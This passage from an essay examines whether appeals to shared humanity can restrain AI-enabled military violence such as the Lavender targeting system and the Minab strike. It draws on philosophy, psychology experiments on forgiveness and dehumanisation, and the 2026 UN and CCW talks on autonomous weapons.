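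His historical example fits poorly with his point about conscience, because human beings aimed and fired the Maxim guns at people they could see, and conscience did not prevent the massacres. The example supports his worry about inequality much better, because it shows what armed men may do when they run little risk themselves. His demand for a conscience in the decision would also permit the hurried checks of Lavender's list if a person's approval were enough to meet it. Owuamanam asks for "meaningful" human control, but whether that would rule out such checks depends almost entirely on how much time and knowledge the person must have.

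He also compares autonomous weapons to poison, which he says the law forbids because its users cannot predict or contain whom it kills. This argument about control applies only to unpredictable weapons, and it doesn't depend on what their victims are owed as human beings. He needs the appeal to every human being to object to a machine that reliably kills exactly the people its owner means it to kill.

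His account of what people have in common is more unusual. Drawing on African traditions such as Ubuntu, he describes a person as formed by relationships rather than as a separate individual who enters into them later. He tests any system by whether it recognizes that web of relationships or only a unit to process. The test is attractive and close in spirit to Rorty's grieving mother, but Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system shows that it needs care. By Abraham's account, the army used a man's family ties to find him at home and gave them no moral weight.

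### Humanity against the enemy, and humanity without a state

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party in 1933, distrusted the word "humanity" in politics. In *The Concept of the Political* (1932), he argued that humanity as a whole cannot wage war because it has no enemy on this planet. A state that claims to fight for humanity is therefore claiming a word that applies to everyone and denying it to its opponent. In his view, the enemy then becomes an outlaw from humanity with whom nobody has to make peace, which makes the war more brutal.

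Schmitt's argument applies to the sentence "our enemies are the enemies of humanity", but not to "their children are as human as ours", which puts people back into the category. The test is whether the speaker would say the same about the dead on the other side. Orwell passes because he applied the thought to a man he had come out to shoot, and Russell and Einstein pass because they addressed both East and West. A campaigner who calls the officers behind Lavender inhuman fails. Avoiding the word "humanity" gives little protection, because Schmitt's own party treated millions of people as less than human in the name of nation and race. His warning applies more strongly when "humanity" means the species. A government that bombed a rival's data centre to save humanity from superintelligence would fit his description almost exactly.

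Hannah Arendt, who fled Nazi Germany and was stateless for more than a decade, thought the appeal protects nobody. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), she looked at the people who lost their citizenship between the world wars. In theory they still had the rights of man, which belong to everyone for being human, but no government had a duty to admit them or to defend those rights. The world, she wrote, "found nothing sacred in the abstract nakedness of being human". These stateless people lacked a "right to have rights", meaning a place in a political community that would take up their case.

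Gaza seems to support Arendt's view, since its people have no state able to defend them. Writing as famine spread there, the political theorist Elke Schwarz said in *Devalued Humanity* (2024) that neither outrage nor rational pleas seemed able to halt the killing. In *Part of Us is Dead* (2024), the legal scholar Shahd Hammouri compares months of work with legal mechanisms to fighting Don Quixote's windmills, and she opens a section with an Egyptian poet's line: "What international community are you calling upon?" These are reports of despair from people close to the cause, and we can't tell from them how many more would have died if everyone had kept quiet. Minab complicates Arendt's view a little, because the girls there belonged to a state with an army and missiles, and it failed to protect them.

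Arendt's objection concerns enforcement. If she is right, an appeal to shared humanity needs courts, treaties or a government that will act on it, and a speaker should address it to the people who control them. Her objection doesn't show that the victims had no claim. Her own remedy depends on such a claim, because somebody still has to explain why a state should admit people to whom it owes nothing as citizens. She wrote that humanity would have to guarantee the right to have rights, and she was not at all sure that it could.

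### Attackers who know that their victims are human

In *Down Girl* (2017), a book about misogyny, the philosopher Kate Manne rejects Rorty's assumption that cruelty begins when people stop seeing others as human. To see someone as human, she argues, is to see a being who can love and suffer, but also one who can compete with you, insult you, disobey you or take what you think is yours. On her account, many attackers see their victims as fully human and hate them for what only a human being could do, such as refusing to accept a lower status.

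Rorty opened his lecture with a Bosnian case that arguably fits Manne's view better than his own. Guards forced prisoners to mutilate each other sexually. Humiliating prisoners in this way makes sense only if the guards know that their victims can feel degraded, so the guards would learn nothing new from being told that their prisoners are human.

An appeal to shared humanity assumes that recognizing people as human leads to sympathy for them. Manne's argument shows that this doesn't always follow, though recognition can still help, as in the small example of Orwell's soldier. If the hearer thinks that the victims are a threat, or that they deserve what happened, the speaker has to address that belief directly, because calling the victims human won't answer it.

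Her account fits hatred best, but much AI-enabled violence involves little hatred. An officer who hurries through Lavender's list need not resent the men on it, or think about them at all. As far as anyone has reported, the reviewers at Minab did not know the girls were there, so their mistake was not a failure to see the girls as human. An appeal to shared humanity just before the strike would have changed nothing unless it had come with evidence that the girls were there, such as a recent photograph of the playground.

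### Who is killing whom

People object to the phrase "we are all human" because it groups the dead with their killers and with people who read about the deaths, and leaves out what separates them. A statement that mourned the girls of Minab as a loss to all humanity could be sincere and still not mention whose missiles killed them. Russell and Einstein asked readers to remember their humanity and forget the rest, which made sense when both sides were about to destroy each other, but when one side does nearly all the killing, forgetting the rest includes forgetting who the attacker is.

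In her openly polemical essay, Hammouri explains how such vagueness can help those responsible. She describes a "false label" as calling something what it is not, and says that layers of these labels, together with distance and technical complexity, let people who facilitate violence claim innocence. She also objects to the demand that Palestinians prove their innocence before anyone mourns them. She criticizes appeals to shared humanity that leave out power, but she does not give up on the idea itself. She writes that a part of "our common humanity" has died, and hopes that collective pain will unite people across many struggles.

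The three steps don't require such silence. A reason to stop the killing is useless unless people know who could stop it, so the last step works better when the speaker names the attacker. Owuamanam does this when he accuses the states that build autonomous weapons of using the consensus rule in Geneva to block talks. Schwarz ends her essay by demanding that people who hold power take concrete responsibility.

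However, a speaker who names the attacker loses part of the audience. Orwell drew up a table of atrocities between 1918 and the early 1940s and found hardly a case in which Left and Right believed the same stories at the same time. People believed reports of the enemy's atrocities and doubted reports of their own side's, without examining the evidence. If a speaker says "American missiles", some Americans may stop listening before the speaker mentions the children. A medic who needs both armies to open a road has good reason to leave the attacker unnamed so that both will listen, but a citizen of the country that fired the missiles has much less reason to do so.

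### Killing by system: Renic and Schwarz against Heller

Manne's hateful attacker and Orwell's reluctant one both look at a particular person. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) examine killing in which no one looks at the victims as individuals. They call it "intensified systematization", meaning violence that puts calculation, classification and efficiency before everything else. They argue that it lowers the moral standing of the targets, erodes the judgement of those who kill, and is built into autonomous weapons.

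Much of the evidence is historical. In the Second Boer War, Lord Kitchener's forces swept the country in drives modelled on a sporting shoot, with a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. The American defence secretary Robert McNamara ran the Vietnam War by body count. This encouraged soldiers to kill as many suspected enemies as they could, and almost anyone in ordinary Vietnamese clothes could be a suspect. In the later American drone programme, according to an intelligence source, analysts stopped using people's names and thought of a target as a "selector". Once a system has categorised someone, that person has almost no way to show that the category is wrong.

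Renic and Schwarz explain what happens to the killers using a 1973 article by the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who named three processes that weaken moral restraint. *Authorisation* means that a legitimate authority approves the violence, so subordinates stop judging it for themselves. *Routinisation* divides the work into small tasks, so people rarely have to ask whether it is right. *Dehumanisation* puts the victims outside the protection of moral rules, and eventually it also diminishes the perpetrators, who no longer act on their own values. Renic and Schwarz argue that AI strengthens all three because operators defer to calculations they don't understand, their task shrinks to a step in a procedure, and the software represents targets only as patterns in data.

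The practice that Abraham's sources describe around Lavender closely matches this list, although Renic and Schwarz were writing about weapons that need no approval at all. Their historical cases are less decisive than they look, because Kitchener and McNamara had no AI. The cases show that a system can coarsen the people inside it, but not whether AI makes that worse. Renic and Schwarz accept that systematic killing is older than the technology, and they say they aren't claiming moral equivalence with genocide. Watching through a screen also doesn't always deaden people. Renic and Schwarz concede in a note that dehumanisation in the drone programme happened mainly at the level of policy, while many accounts of the strikes themselves stress intimacy and psychological strain.

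The definition of dehumanisation is also a problem. In *Devalued Humanity*, Schwarz says that an AI system objectifies and dehumanises a person by identifying them as a target. In the same paragraph she relies on the philosopher David Livingstone Smith, who defines dehumanisation as an attitude, a way of thinking that exists before the violence. Software has no attitudes, so on Smith's definition it cannot dehumanise anyone, though it can make it easier for its users to do so. That weaker claim is enough for her purpose, and psychologists could test it.

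The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller thinks arguments of this kind rest on too favourable a view of human beings. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he disputes the claims that only a human can make a moral judgement about killing, suffer for it, run a risk in doing it, or kill with dignity. In his view, an autonomous weapon carries out targeting rules that people wrote and does not "decide" anything itself. He adds that the people whom critics want to keep in control are prone to overconfidence, stereotyping and seeing what they expect to see, and that combat makes all three worse. He concludes that when it comes to obeying the laws of war, "humans are the problem, not the solution".

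Heller's strongest criticism is of the view that autonomous weapons are wrong in themselves. People who hold that view would have to forbid such weapons even if using them led to fewer civilian deaths. If soldiers would kill 100 civilians in taking a town and machines would kill 60, anyone who still chooses the soldiers has to justify that choice to the 40 additional people who would die, who are as human as anyone else. An appeal to shared humanity can therefore support using the machines, if they really would kill fewer civilians.

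Schwarz and Renic (2025) reply in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* that they do not idealise soldiers, and they accept that people in war are flawed and often cruel. They argue that a human being can at least understand what it means to kill someone, while a machine cannot and so stands outside laws that people made for one another. They also call the belief that autonomous weapons will one day behave better than people "an article of faith". Heller bases his confidence in machine vision partly on company claims, including a 94.78% accuracy rate for recognising objects and a promotional video for a weapon detector meant for shopping malls and hotels. Neither is much evidence of how such systems would perform on a battlefield.

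Schwarz and Renic are right about the evidence, but this does not answer Heller's hypothetical. They would still have to oppose the machines if these proved safer, and they say little about what they would tell the 40. Heller's argument is weak too, because he compares a flawed human being with a machine that perceives accurately and reasons well, which nobody has yet fielded. The tools that armies use now often leave the decisions to people but rush them. Schwarz and Renic cite an account of Maven in which a user could sign off 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Heller's reply, *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), ended the exchange but did not settle it. *Programmed to Obey* (2025) calls the question of whether such weapons can outperform humans an "ongoing debate" and takes no side.

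The lawyer Christof Heyns, who called such killing "death by algorithm" (Heyns, 2017), observed that a person facing a machine has no way, "futile or not", to appeal to the humanity of the enemy. Better accuracy would not restore that chance. Orwell's runner was a soldier on duty who had not surrendered, so the laws of war would have allowed Orwell to shoot him, and a machine that followed those laws perfectly could have fired. Because the shot would have been legal, counting violations, as Heller does, would miss the loss. How much weight the loss deserves depends on how often soldiers hold their fire as Orwell did, compared with how often they shoot people whom a careful machine would have spared, and no one has a reliable count of either.

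## What experiments show about appeals to shared humanity

Rorty thought that people who came to see strangers as fellow human beings would treat them better, while Manne argues that many attackers already see their victims as human. Psychologists have tested several claims like these since the early 2000s. In a typical experiment, researchers randomly assign half the participants to read or answer something that presents two groups as human beings. The other half think about the same groups as separate peoples. Everyone then answers the same questions about guilt, forgiveness or protest, and any average difference between the halves comes either from the wording or from chance.

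### Turning two groups into one

Most of these experiments are based on the *common ingroup identity model*. People tend to favour whichever group they count as "us", and *Unpacking all-inclusive superordinate categories* explains that the model's aim is to redirect this favouritism rather than remove it. If two quarrelling hospital departments come to see themselves as one staff, each should extend to the other some of the goodwill it used to keep for its own members. Humanity is the largest group of this kind. In the 1950s the American psychologist Gordon Allport drew it as the outermost of a set of circles with the family at the centre, and asked whether people could belong to anything so large as they belong to a family or a nation.

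*The Effect of Social Categorization and Holocaust Salience on Forgiveness* (Wohl, 2003) describes how the same woman may think of herself as an individual, a Jew or a human being, depending on what the situation brings to mind. Each description depends on a contrast. She stands out as an individual among other Jews and as a Jew among Germans, but she stands out as a human only beside something that isn't human, which seldom happens in ordinary life. This may be part of the reason the signatories of the Russell-Einstein manifesto found the word "mankind" so vague.

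In 2020 Jackson, Castelo and Gray reported six studies, with more than 3,000 participants in all, on whether robot workers could make people less prejudiced. Reminding participants that robots were taking over more jobs lowered their prejudice towards people of other races and religions. In a simulated economy, it also led them to pay workers from different groups more equally. The researchers thought the contrast with robots made all humans seem like one group.

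Campaigners who set humans against machines, as Owuamanam does in the title of his plea, may not get the same effect. The robots in those studies competed with workers of every race and religion, which made them a common rival. But an army uses a targeting system against other people, and citizens of that army's country may well see the system as on their side.

### Victims forgive more, and may protest less

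In 2005, Wohl and the psychologist Nyla Branscombe published the best-known test of the model as applied to humanity as a whole. Jewish North Americans judged Germans, and Native Canadians judged White Canadians. Thinking in terms of human beings made both groups more forgiving. Wohl's 2003 thesis describes two experiments of this kind in detail.

In one experiment, 47 members of a Jewish students' association at the University of Kansas filled in an online questionnaire. Some read that in the Holocaust Germans had behaved aggressively towards Jews, and the others read that humans had behaved aggressively towards other humans. On a scale from 1 to 8, willingness to forgive today's Germans averaged 4.52 among those who read about Germans and Jews, and 5.84 among those who read about humans. Psychologists often express such a gap as *Cohen's d*, the difference between the two averages divided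 by the typical spread of the answers (their standard deviation). Here d was 1.20, where by convention 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. Those who read about humans were also less inclined to say that today's Germans should feel guilty (d = 0.83).

Wohl noticed that one text in this design named the perpetrators and the other named nobody, so the naming alone might explain the result. He ran the experiment again with 37 Jewish students at the University of Alberta. He dropped the sentence about German aggression and instead asked participants in that group whether they were Jewish or not and German or not. The effect on forgiveness was smaller, at d = 0.72. With so few participants, the estimate is very rough, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 1.4. Still, part of the original result may have come from leaving out who did it. People object to the same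 omission when they hear "we are all human" after an air strike.

The extra forgiveness also had a less heart-warming explanation than the theory suggests, because it came from seeing the crime as less unusual. Participants who had read about humans did rate Germans and Jews as more alike. But they also agreed more strongly that mass killings of this kind have happened throughout history, and in Wohl's statistical analysis this belief accounted for the extra forgiveness. The analysis left out the similarity ratings, so a feeling of closeness may have mattered too. Wohl then tested the reverse order, in which forgiving changes a person's view of history. It fitted the data worse, but a comparison like that can't prove which change came first.

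It also matters that Wohl asked these students about forgiving today's Germans, most of whom were born after the Holocaust. A mother in Minab who considered forgiveness would be thinking about living people who approved or launched the missile and whose government could bomb her city again.

In *Appealing to common humanity increases forgiveness but reduces collective action among victims*, Greenaway, Quinn and Louis (2011) ran an experiment with 109 participants from a group that had suffered a historical atrocity. Those who received the appeal forgave the perpetrators more, but they were less willing to take *collective action*, or act together on the group's behalf, such as by signing a petition or joining a march. The appeal had both effects by making participants identify less with their own group. People who think of themselves mainly as human beings have less reason to march as members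 of their group. If the same happened after AI-enabled violence, the loss of collective action would usually outweigh the gain in forgiveness, because survivors need answers from an army and a software company and are unlikely to get them without pressure.

This finding may not apply widely. In *The effect of common humanity on forgiveness and collective action*, Uluğ, Acar and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect among Alevis, a religious minority who live mainly in Turkey. Greenaway was one of the researchers, so bias from rival researchers does not explain the result. In their first study, with 222 participants, the message failed at the first step because it did not make people more aware of their common human identity. It also did not change forgiveness or the intention to protest. A repeat with 164 participants had the same outcome.

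In that repeat, Alevis also described their community's norms in their own words, including humanism and peacefulness among them. Uluğ and her colleagues then tested, with another 183 people, whether a reminder of common humanity might add nothing because Alevis already think in those terms. They found that Alevi norms made no difference to how the message worked.

The appeal could have had a small effect that the researchers missed. With 222 people divided into two equal groups, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if d is about 0.38 or more. But a speaker evidently can't rely on a few sentences about common humanity even to change how listeners see themselves.

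Appealing to a narrower common group than humanity might work better during a conflict. Shnabel et al. (2013) studied *competitive victimhood*, the tendency of each side to insist that it has suffered more, among Israeli Jews and Palestinians. When participants thought of both peoples as sharing the identity of victims, this competition decreased. Such an appeal is more specific than "we are all human" because it refers to something that has happened to both sides, and in this respect it resembles Rorty's story of the grieving mother. But it could cause offence after an attack in which nearly all the dead were on one side.

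Such appeals compete with other messages, and wartime politicians remind people of past suffering far more often than anyone reminds them of their common humanity. In two further experiments, Wohl reminded some Jewish participants of the Holocaust before asking them about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The reminder had a damaging effect on how they saw the conflict.

### On the attackers' side, the appeal can become an excuse

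People whose own group did the harm respond differently. *Awareness of Common Humanity Reduces Empathy and Heightens Expectations of Forgiveness* (Greenaway, Louis and Wohl, 2012) reports three experiments. In the first, with 41 members of a perpetrator group, those who thought about the victims as fellow humans expected more forgiveness from them. In the second, with 74 people, this expectation rose only when the wrong felt distant in time. In the third, with 70 people, those who expected to be forgiven felt less remorse, and a loss of empathy for the victims helped to explain the pattern. Recognizing the victims' shared humanity seems to have reduced sympathy for them in these experiments.

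The finding about time concerns how long ago an event felt, rather than its date, so it is only somewhat reassuring that the attacks in Gaza and Minab are recent. A citizen who wants to stop thinking about Minab may feel that it happened long ago well before an inquiry publishes anything.

In *Moral duty or moral defence?*, Morton and Postmes (2011) offer an explanation. If everyone is human and humans do terrible things, then a group that did something terrible is not unusually bad. Among 58 members of a perpetrator group, those who saw more shared humanity with the victims felt less guilt and expected more forgiveness. This seems to have been a correlation, so people who felt little guilt may have been more inclined to see shared humanity. Their other study, with 52 people, found the effect only when there was some doubt about the group's morality. This fits the idea that people use shared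 humanity to defend their group, since those confident in its morality have no need to defend it.

Seeing an attacker as human does not always make people gentler towards him, and the effect also depends on how they view human nature. In *What does it mean to be human?* (2011), 83 British participants considered the torture of Iraqi prisoners by British soldiers. They felt less guilty and justified the torture more when they thought in terms of human beings and had a bleak image of humanity in mind. Another 86 British participants considered terrorism against Britain. The same combination made them more understanding of the terrorists, but also more supportive of states using extreme force to defend borders and prevent attacks.

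Wohl's students seem to have had much the same thought as these British participants, that this is what people do. That thought may help a victim let go of resentment, but it also gives a perpetrator an excuse. After Minab, an official could say that human error occurs in every war, which would be true but would not commit anyone to act. A speaker who wants the attackers' side to act would do better to talk about the girls who died there than about human nature, and to say who fired the missiles.

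All of these samples are very small. An experiment that splits 41 people into two roughly equal groups has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if d is about 0.87 or more. Journals also prefer to publish positive results, so the effects reported in small studies are probably too large on average. This research gives good reason to think an appeal can backfire among perpetrators, but we can't use it to estimate how often that happens.

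### Violence for gain and violence thought deserved

Whether an appeal restrains an attacker may depend on his motive. *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (Rai, Valdesolo and Graham, 2017) distinguishes between the two kinds of violence in its title. In instrumental violence, the attacker doesn't want to hurt anyone but does so to get something else. Behavioral Scientist's *Our Enemies Are Human. That’s Why We Want To Kill Them* gives the example of a robber who shoots someone for their money. In moral violence, the attacker wants the victim to suffer because he believes the victim deserves it.

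Across five experiments, dehumanising the victims increased violence for gain but not violence that people thought was deserved. The researchers' explanation is that a punisher wants his victim to feel the pain and understand the reason for it, which requires a mind. Manne's hateful attackers fit this description closely. Experiments on serious violence have to rely on what people say they would do or accept, because researchers cannot ethically let participants seriously hurt anyone.

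A single air strike can involve both motives. An officer who approves bombing a junior fighter's home may believe the fighter deserves to die. He is unlikely to believe this about the neighbours, and would presumably spare them if he could kill the fighter alone. Their deaths are violence for gain, although the gain is military. If Rai and colleagues are right, an appeal has some chance of making him hesitate to kill the neighbours, but very little chance of making him hesitate to kill the fighter. Even this assumes that a plea can undo dehumanisation in an officer with a long list of targets, which nobody has shown.

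Critics led by Fincher objected that the experiments had used too narrow an idea of dehumanisation. *Reply to Fincher et al* (Rai, Valdesolo and Graham, 2018) answered that both sides agreed on the main point, that people who overlook their victims' thoughts and feelings become indifferent enough to harm them for gain. The researchers called their narrow definition "a feature of our research, not a bug". The definition also fits AI-enabled killing fairly well, because an officer who sees a name and a score for 20 seconds has little occasion to consider what that person thinks or feels.

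Ginges argues in *The social psychology of extreme violence* that dehumanization and perceived threat work together in real conflicts. Groups that attack civilians usually describe them as both less than human and a malevolent threat, and measures of each belief predict support for violence against civilians. An appeal to shared humanity does not change the belief that they are a threat.

### Whether dehumanisation is more than dislike

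The psychologist Harriet Over doubts that dehumanisation explains as much violence as people think. Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, set out her case and similar ones before testing them. One argument is that propagandists who call a people vermin also call them criminals and traitors, which only humans can be. Over and a colleague also found that people attribute bad but human traits, such as arrogance and corruption, to groups described with animal slurs. In the most extreme version of this view, "dehumanisation" is just a vivid word for intense dislike. Reminding people that their enemies are human would then tell them something they already believe.

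To test this, Landry and colleagues first pooled 120 existing results from 128,022 participants. Much of this research measures dehumanisation by showing participants a picture of human evolution, from an ancestor on all fours to an upright modern human, and asking how "evolved" members of a group are. The researchers then surveyed 3,773 people about the conflicts between Russia and Ukraine and between Israelis and Palestinians (with participants from the Palestinian diaspora), and about one conflict each in India and the United States. Finally, they ran an experiment with 753 Americans. They concluded that dehumanisation differs from dislike, that people often mean it literally, and that it is especially strongly linked to support for violence, even after accounting for dislike. The experiment indicated that dehumanisation can also help cause that support.

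This evidence is much better than any from the forgiveness experiments. The pooled samples are hundreds of times larger, and some participants belonged to peoples at war. Over may still be right about many particular attackers, but it is now hard to maintain that dehumanisation is only dislike. The result is also compatible with Rai's distinction, although Landry and colleagues think dehumanisation can also contribute to violence that seems deserved, by making a group look so depraved that killing its members seems righteous.

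Most of this evidence concerns people who knowingly rate others as closer to animals. Critics of AI targeting fear instead that an officer sees only a score or a dot on a map and never forms an opinion of the person. Landry and colleagues deliberately left subtler forms of dehumanisation out of their study. We can therefore learn little from their findings about a tired soldier who doesn't think about Palestinians, though the findings may apply to one who thinks that Palestinians are animals.

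### Onlookers and the faces of targets

In *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, Lushenko (2025) contrasts *animalistic* dehumanisation, which arouses contempt or disgust, with *mechanistic* dehumanisation, which reduces people to objects or data and leaves the observer indifferent. Campaigners often claim that drones and autonomous weapons win public support through mechanistic dehumanisation. According to Lushenko, nobody had tested this claim.

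He and his co-authors have therefore run a survey experiment with representative samples of Americans and Israelis. The experiment varies whether the target of a drone strike is presented in words or pictures, and whether an operator or a machine makes the decision. His article gives no results, but he expected that pictures reducing people to objects would probably affect support more than words likening them to animals.

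In earlier surveys, Lushenko and his colleagues told Americans about drone strikes and varied the target's skin colour and location, and in other versions the target's sex, race and role. None of these details raised support much, and in both studies support was highest among participants who received none of them. Lushenko suggests that people may find a strike harder to approve when they know more about the target, as Rorty would have expected.

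This is limited evidence, because the participants without details had also read less and may have imagined an obvious terrorist. Many experiments on military technology have a related weakness. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* points out that they focus almost entirely on Americans and often describe the targets as terrorists, which may inflate approval. People may respond quite differently to victims such as a schoolgirl in Minab or a fighter's neighbour in Gaza.

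### The experiment that nobody has run

No one appears to have published an experiment on an appeal to shared humanity after AI-enabled violence. Lushenko's survey comes closest, but it varies how a target looks and doesn't include an appeal on anyone's behalf. The studies of victims and perpetrators mostly concern past atrocities, and they record what people say they feel or intend, which may differ from what they do.

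A better experiment could give participants an account of one strike, modelled closely on a real one. Half would read that software had proposed the building as a target, and half that analysts had, with the same number of deaths in both versions. Within each half, some would then read a plea on behalf of the victims as fellow human beings, while the rest read a factual text of equal length. Comparing the four groups would show whether the plea has any effect, and whether that effect changes when software proposed the target. It could change in either direction, because people may feel less anger about a computer's mistake than about a person's, or they may find it especially horrible that a machine picked out a school.

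The researchers could then vary whether the plea refers to humanity in general or describes one child, and whether it names the country that launched the missile. Based on the work of Greenaway, Morton and Postmes, a general plea that names no attacker would probably have the least effect on the attacking country's own citizens. The experiment should include them, along with people from the country under attack and readers elsewhere, because an appeal that moves onlookers could still make survivors less willing to protest.

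Participants' actions would be a better measure than their opinions. Participants could receive a few dollars and choose whether to keep the money or give it to survivors. American participants could also choose whether to send a real letter asking Congress to press for the release of the Minab inquiry. The researchers should follow up a month later to see whether any effect had lasted.

Such a study would need many more people than earlier ones. If the plea had an effect of d = 0.4 when analysts chose the target but only 0.2 when software did, researchers would need about 780 people in each of the four groups, or more than 3,100 altogether, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly 29 times the sample in which Greenaway and her colleagues found that forgiveness rose and the will to protest fell. It is still feasible, since Landry and colleagues surveyed more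 people than that across their four conflicts.

Researchers would need to test trained officers, not civilians, to learn whether an appeal can influence the people who approve targets. The officers would review a simulated target list with some wrong entries, which they could identify by looking further. One group would see only a score for each target, a second would also see a general reminder that the people on the list are human beings, and a third would see a recent photograph of the building and a line about who uses it. The researchers would record how long each officer spent on an entry and how many of the wrong ones he approved. If Minab is any guide, the photograph would prevent more mistakes than the reminder.

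## Appeals to shared humanity in the talks on autonomous weapons

Hannah Arendt thought that an appeal to shared humanity protects nobody until some institution acts on it. In war, the law is the nearest thing to such an institution, because it binds an officer whether or not a plea moves him. Campaigners have spent more than a decade trying to turn the moral objection to autonomous weapons into a treaty. By the autumn of 2026 most of the world's governments supported them, but in November those governments still could not agree to start negotiating one.

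### The Martens clause

The law of war already contains an appeal to humanity. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, delegates disagreed about whether civilians could lawfully take up arms against an occupying army. Small countries such as Belgium feared that the new rules would favour the large armies most likely to invade them. Fyodor Martens, a lawyer in the Russian delegation, avoided settling the dispute by proposing a declaration that the conference placed in the preamble to its rules. Under the declaration, where the written rules did not cover a case, people would still have the protection of principles drawn from custom, "the laws of humanity" and "the requirements of the public conscience".

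The modern wording of the clause is in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which refers to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Governments also put the clause in the preamble to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty under which the talks on autonomous weapons take place.

Lawyers have never agreed on the legal effect of the Martens Clause. On a narrow reading, it only restates that customary law still applies where no treaty does. Britain took roughly this view when the International Court of Justice considered nuclear weapons in the 1990s, arguing that a weapon could be illegal only under some other rule. Other lawyers use the clause to interpret unclear rules, preferring the meaning that better protects people. On the broadest reading, the clause has legal force of its own, as Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen argued in his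 dissent in the nuclear weapons case.

Readings of the Martens Clause differ on whether an autonomous gun that reliably shoots only enemy soldiers would be legal. On the narrow reading it is legal, because no custom or treaty forbids it. A lawyer who uses the clause as a guide to interpreting existing law might argue that the duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful requires a person able to cancel it. On the boldest reading, the gun is illegal if it offends the public conscience, regardless of its accuracy.

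Someone would then have to establish what the public conscience is. An Ipsos survey for Stop Killer Robots, published in 2021, found that 61% of adults in 28 countries opposed autonomous weapons. But the political scientist Michael Horowitz found in 2016 that Americans became much more willing to use them when told this would protect American troops. The Martens Clause doesn't specify which of these results reflects the public conscience, or whether a poll is the right way to measure it.

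The court's 1996 opinion praised the clause as "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology", but left open whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake. Since the clause did not settle that question, it is unlikely to settle whether an accurate autonomous gun, which is far less destructive, is lawful. Campaigners seem to accept this in practice, because they cite the clause as a reason for a treaty, which they would hardly need if the clause already banned the weapons.

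### What the religious leaders, the pope and the UN asked for

In 2021 religious groups issued a joint "Plea for Preserving Our Shared Humanity", which opposed leaving decisions about life and death to machines. Shared humanity was a natural basis for the statement because several faiths can't speak together from one faith's doctrine. Of the main appeals, this is the furthest from a legal text, because people who agree that life is sacred may still disagree about which weapons to ban.

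Pope Leo XIV came closer to stating a rule in his first encyclical (a letter of authoritative Catholic teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), published on 25 May 2026. He wrote that the decision to use lethal force must stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control" and that nobody may delegate it to "opaque or automated processes". Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) presents this as continuing the church's long-held position. Leo's predecessor, Francis, had asked G7 leaders in 2024 to ban weapons that operate without human involvement, but according to National Catholic Register's *Can Wars Still Be Just?* no earlier encyclical had included such an appeal.

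The encyclical also discusses whether a war can still be just. Catholic teaching has long set conditions for this, and the Register quotes several from the Catechism, the church's summary of its doctrine. A war needs real prospects of success, for example, and must not cause "evils and disorders graver than the evil to be eliminated". The Catechism adds that the power of modern weapons weighs very heavily in that judgement. These conditions apply to the decision to go to war, while Leo's sentence about lethal force applies to how a war is fought. His sentence makes no exception for a good cause, so an army defending its country from invasion would also have to keep people in control.

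In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric jointly asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. They renewed the appeal in August 2026, with the deadline almost past. *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (The Irish Times, 2026) highlights the warning "We are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

The ICRC has also proposed terms for a treaty. The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’* says it wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't predict and those designed or used to target human beings directly, and to restrict the rest. Like Owuamanam's comparison to poison, the objection to unpredictable weapons doesn't need the appeal to humanity, but the ban on targeting people does. That ban depends on something like the claim by Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, that machines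 "cannot understand the value of human life". Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'* quotes the claim from an appeal he made three days before the conference.

### The October vote

On 29 October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state, voted 163 to 5 for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. Nine countries abstained, including China, Saudi Arabia and Iran, where schoolgirls had died at Minab eight months earlier.

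The earlier votes, which Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) and Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* record, show how little the majority moved while its demands grew:

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | What the resolution sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | A report from the Secretary-General |
| General Assembly, 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Open consultations in New York |
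| First Committee, 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completed elements of an instrument, with a view to later negotiations |
| First Committee, 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations on rules |

A government commits itself to little by asking for a report. But 163 governments still voted yes when the resolution called for negotiations, which is better evidence of support than the totals alone. Even so, the vote did not oblige anyone to act, because such resolutions are recommendations.

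China's abstention is harder to interpret than the five votes against. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, told AFP that China maintains a calculated ambiguity. Her example, reported in Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, is that China favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured". This commits China to nothing, since it can decide when that is.

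### Five days in Geneva

The CCW's 128 member states hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh opened on 16 November 2026. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on 5 September, after long talks among government experts, the states agreed on a text defining these weapons. The experts' final report also set out "elements for an instrument". Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) includes a joint call with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots for a one-year mandate to turn those elements into a binding protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations, while the United States wanted five years to draft a non-binding text.

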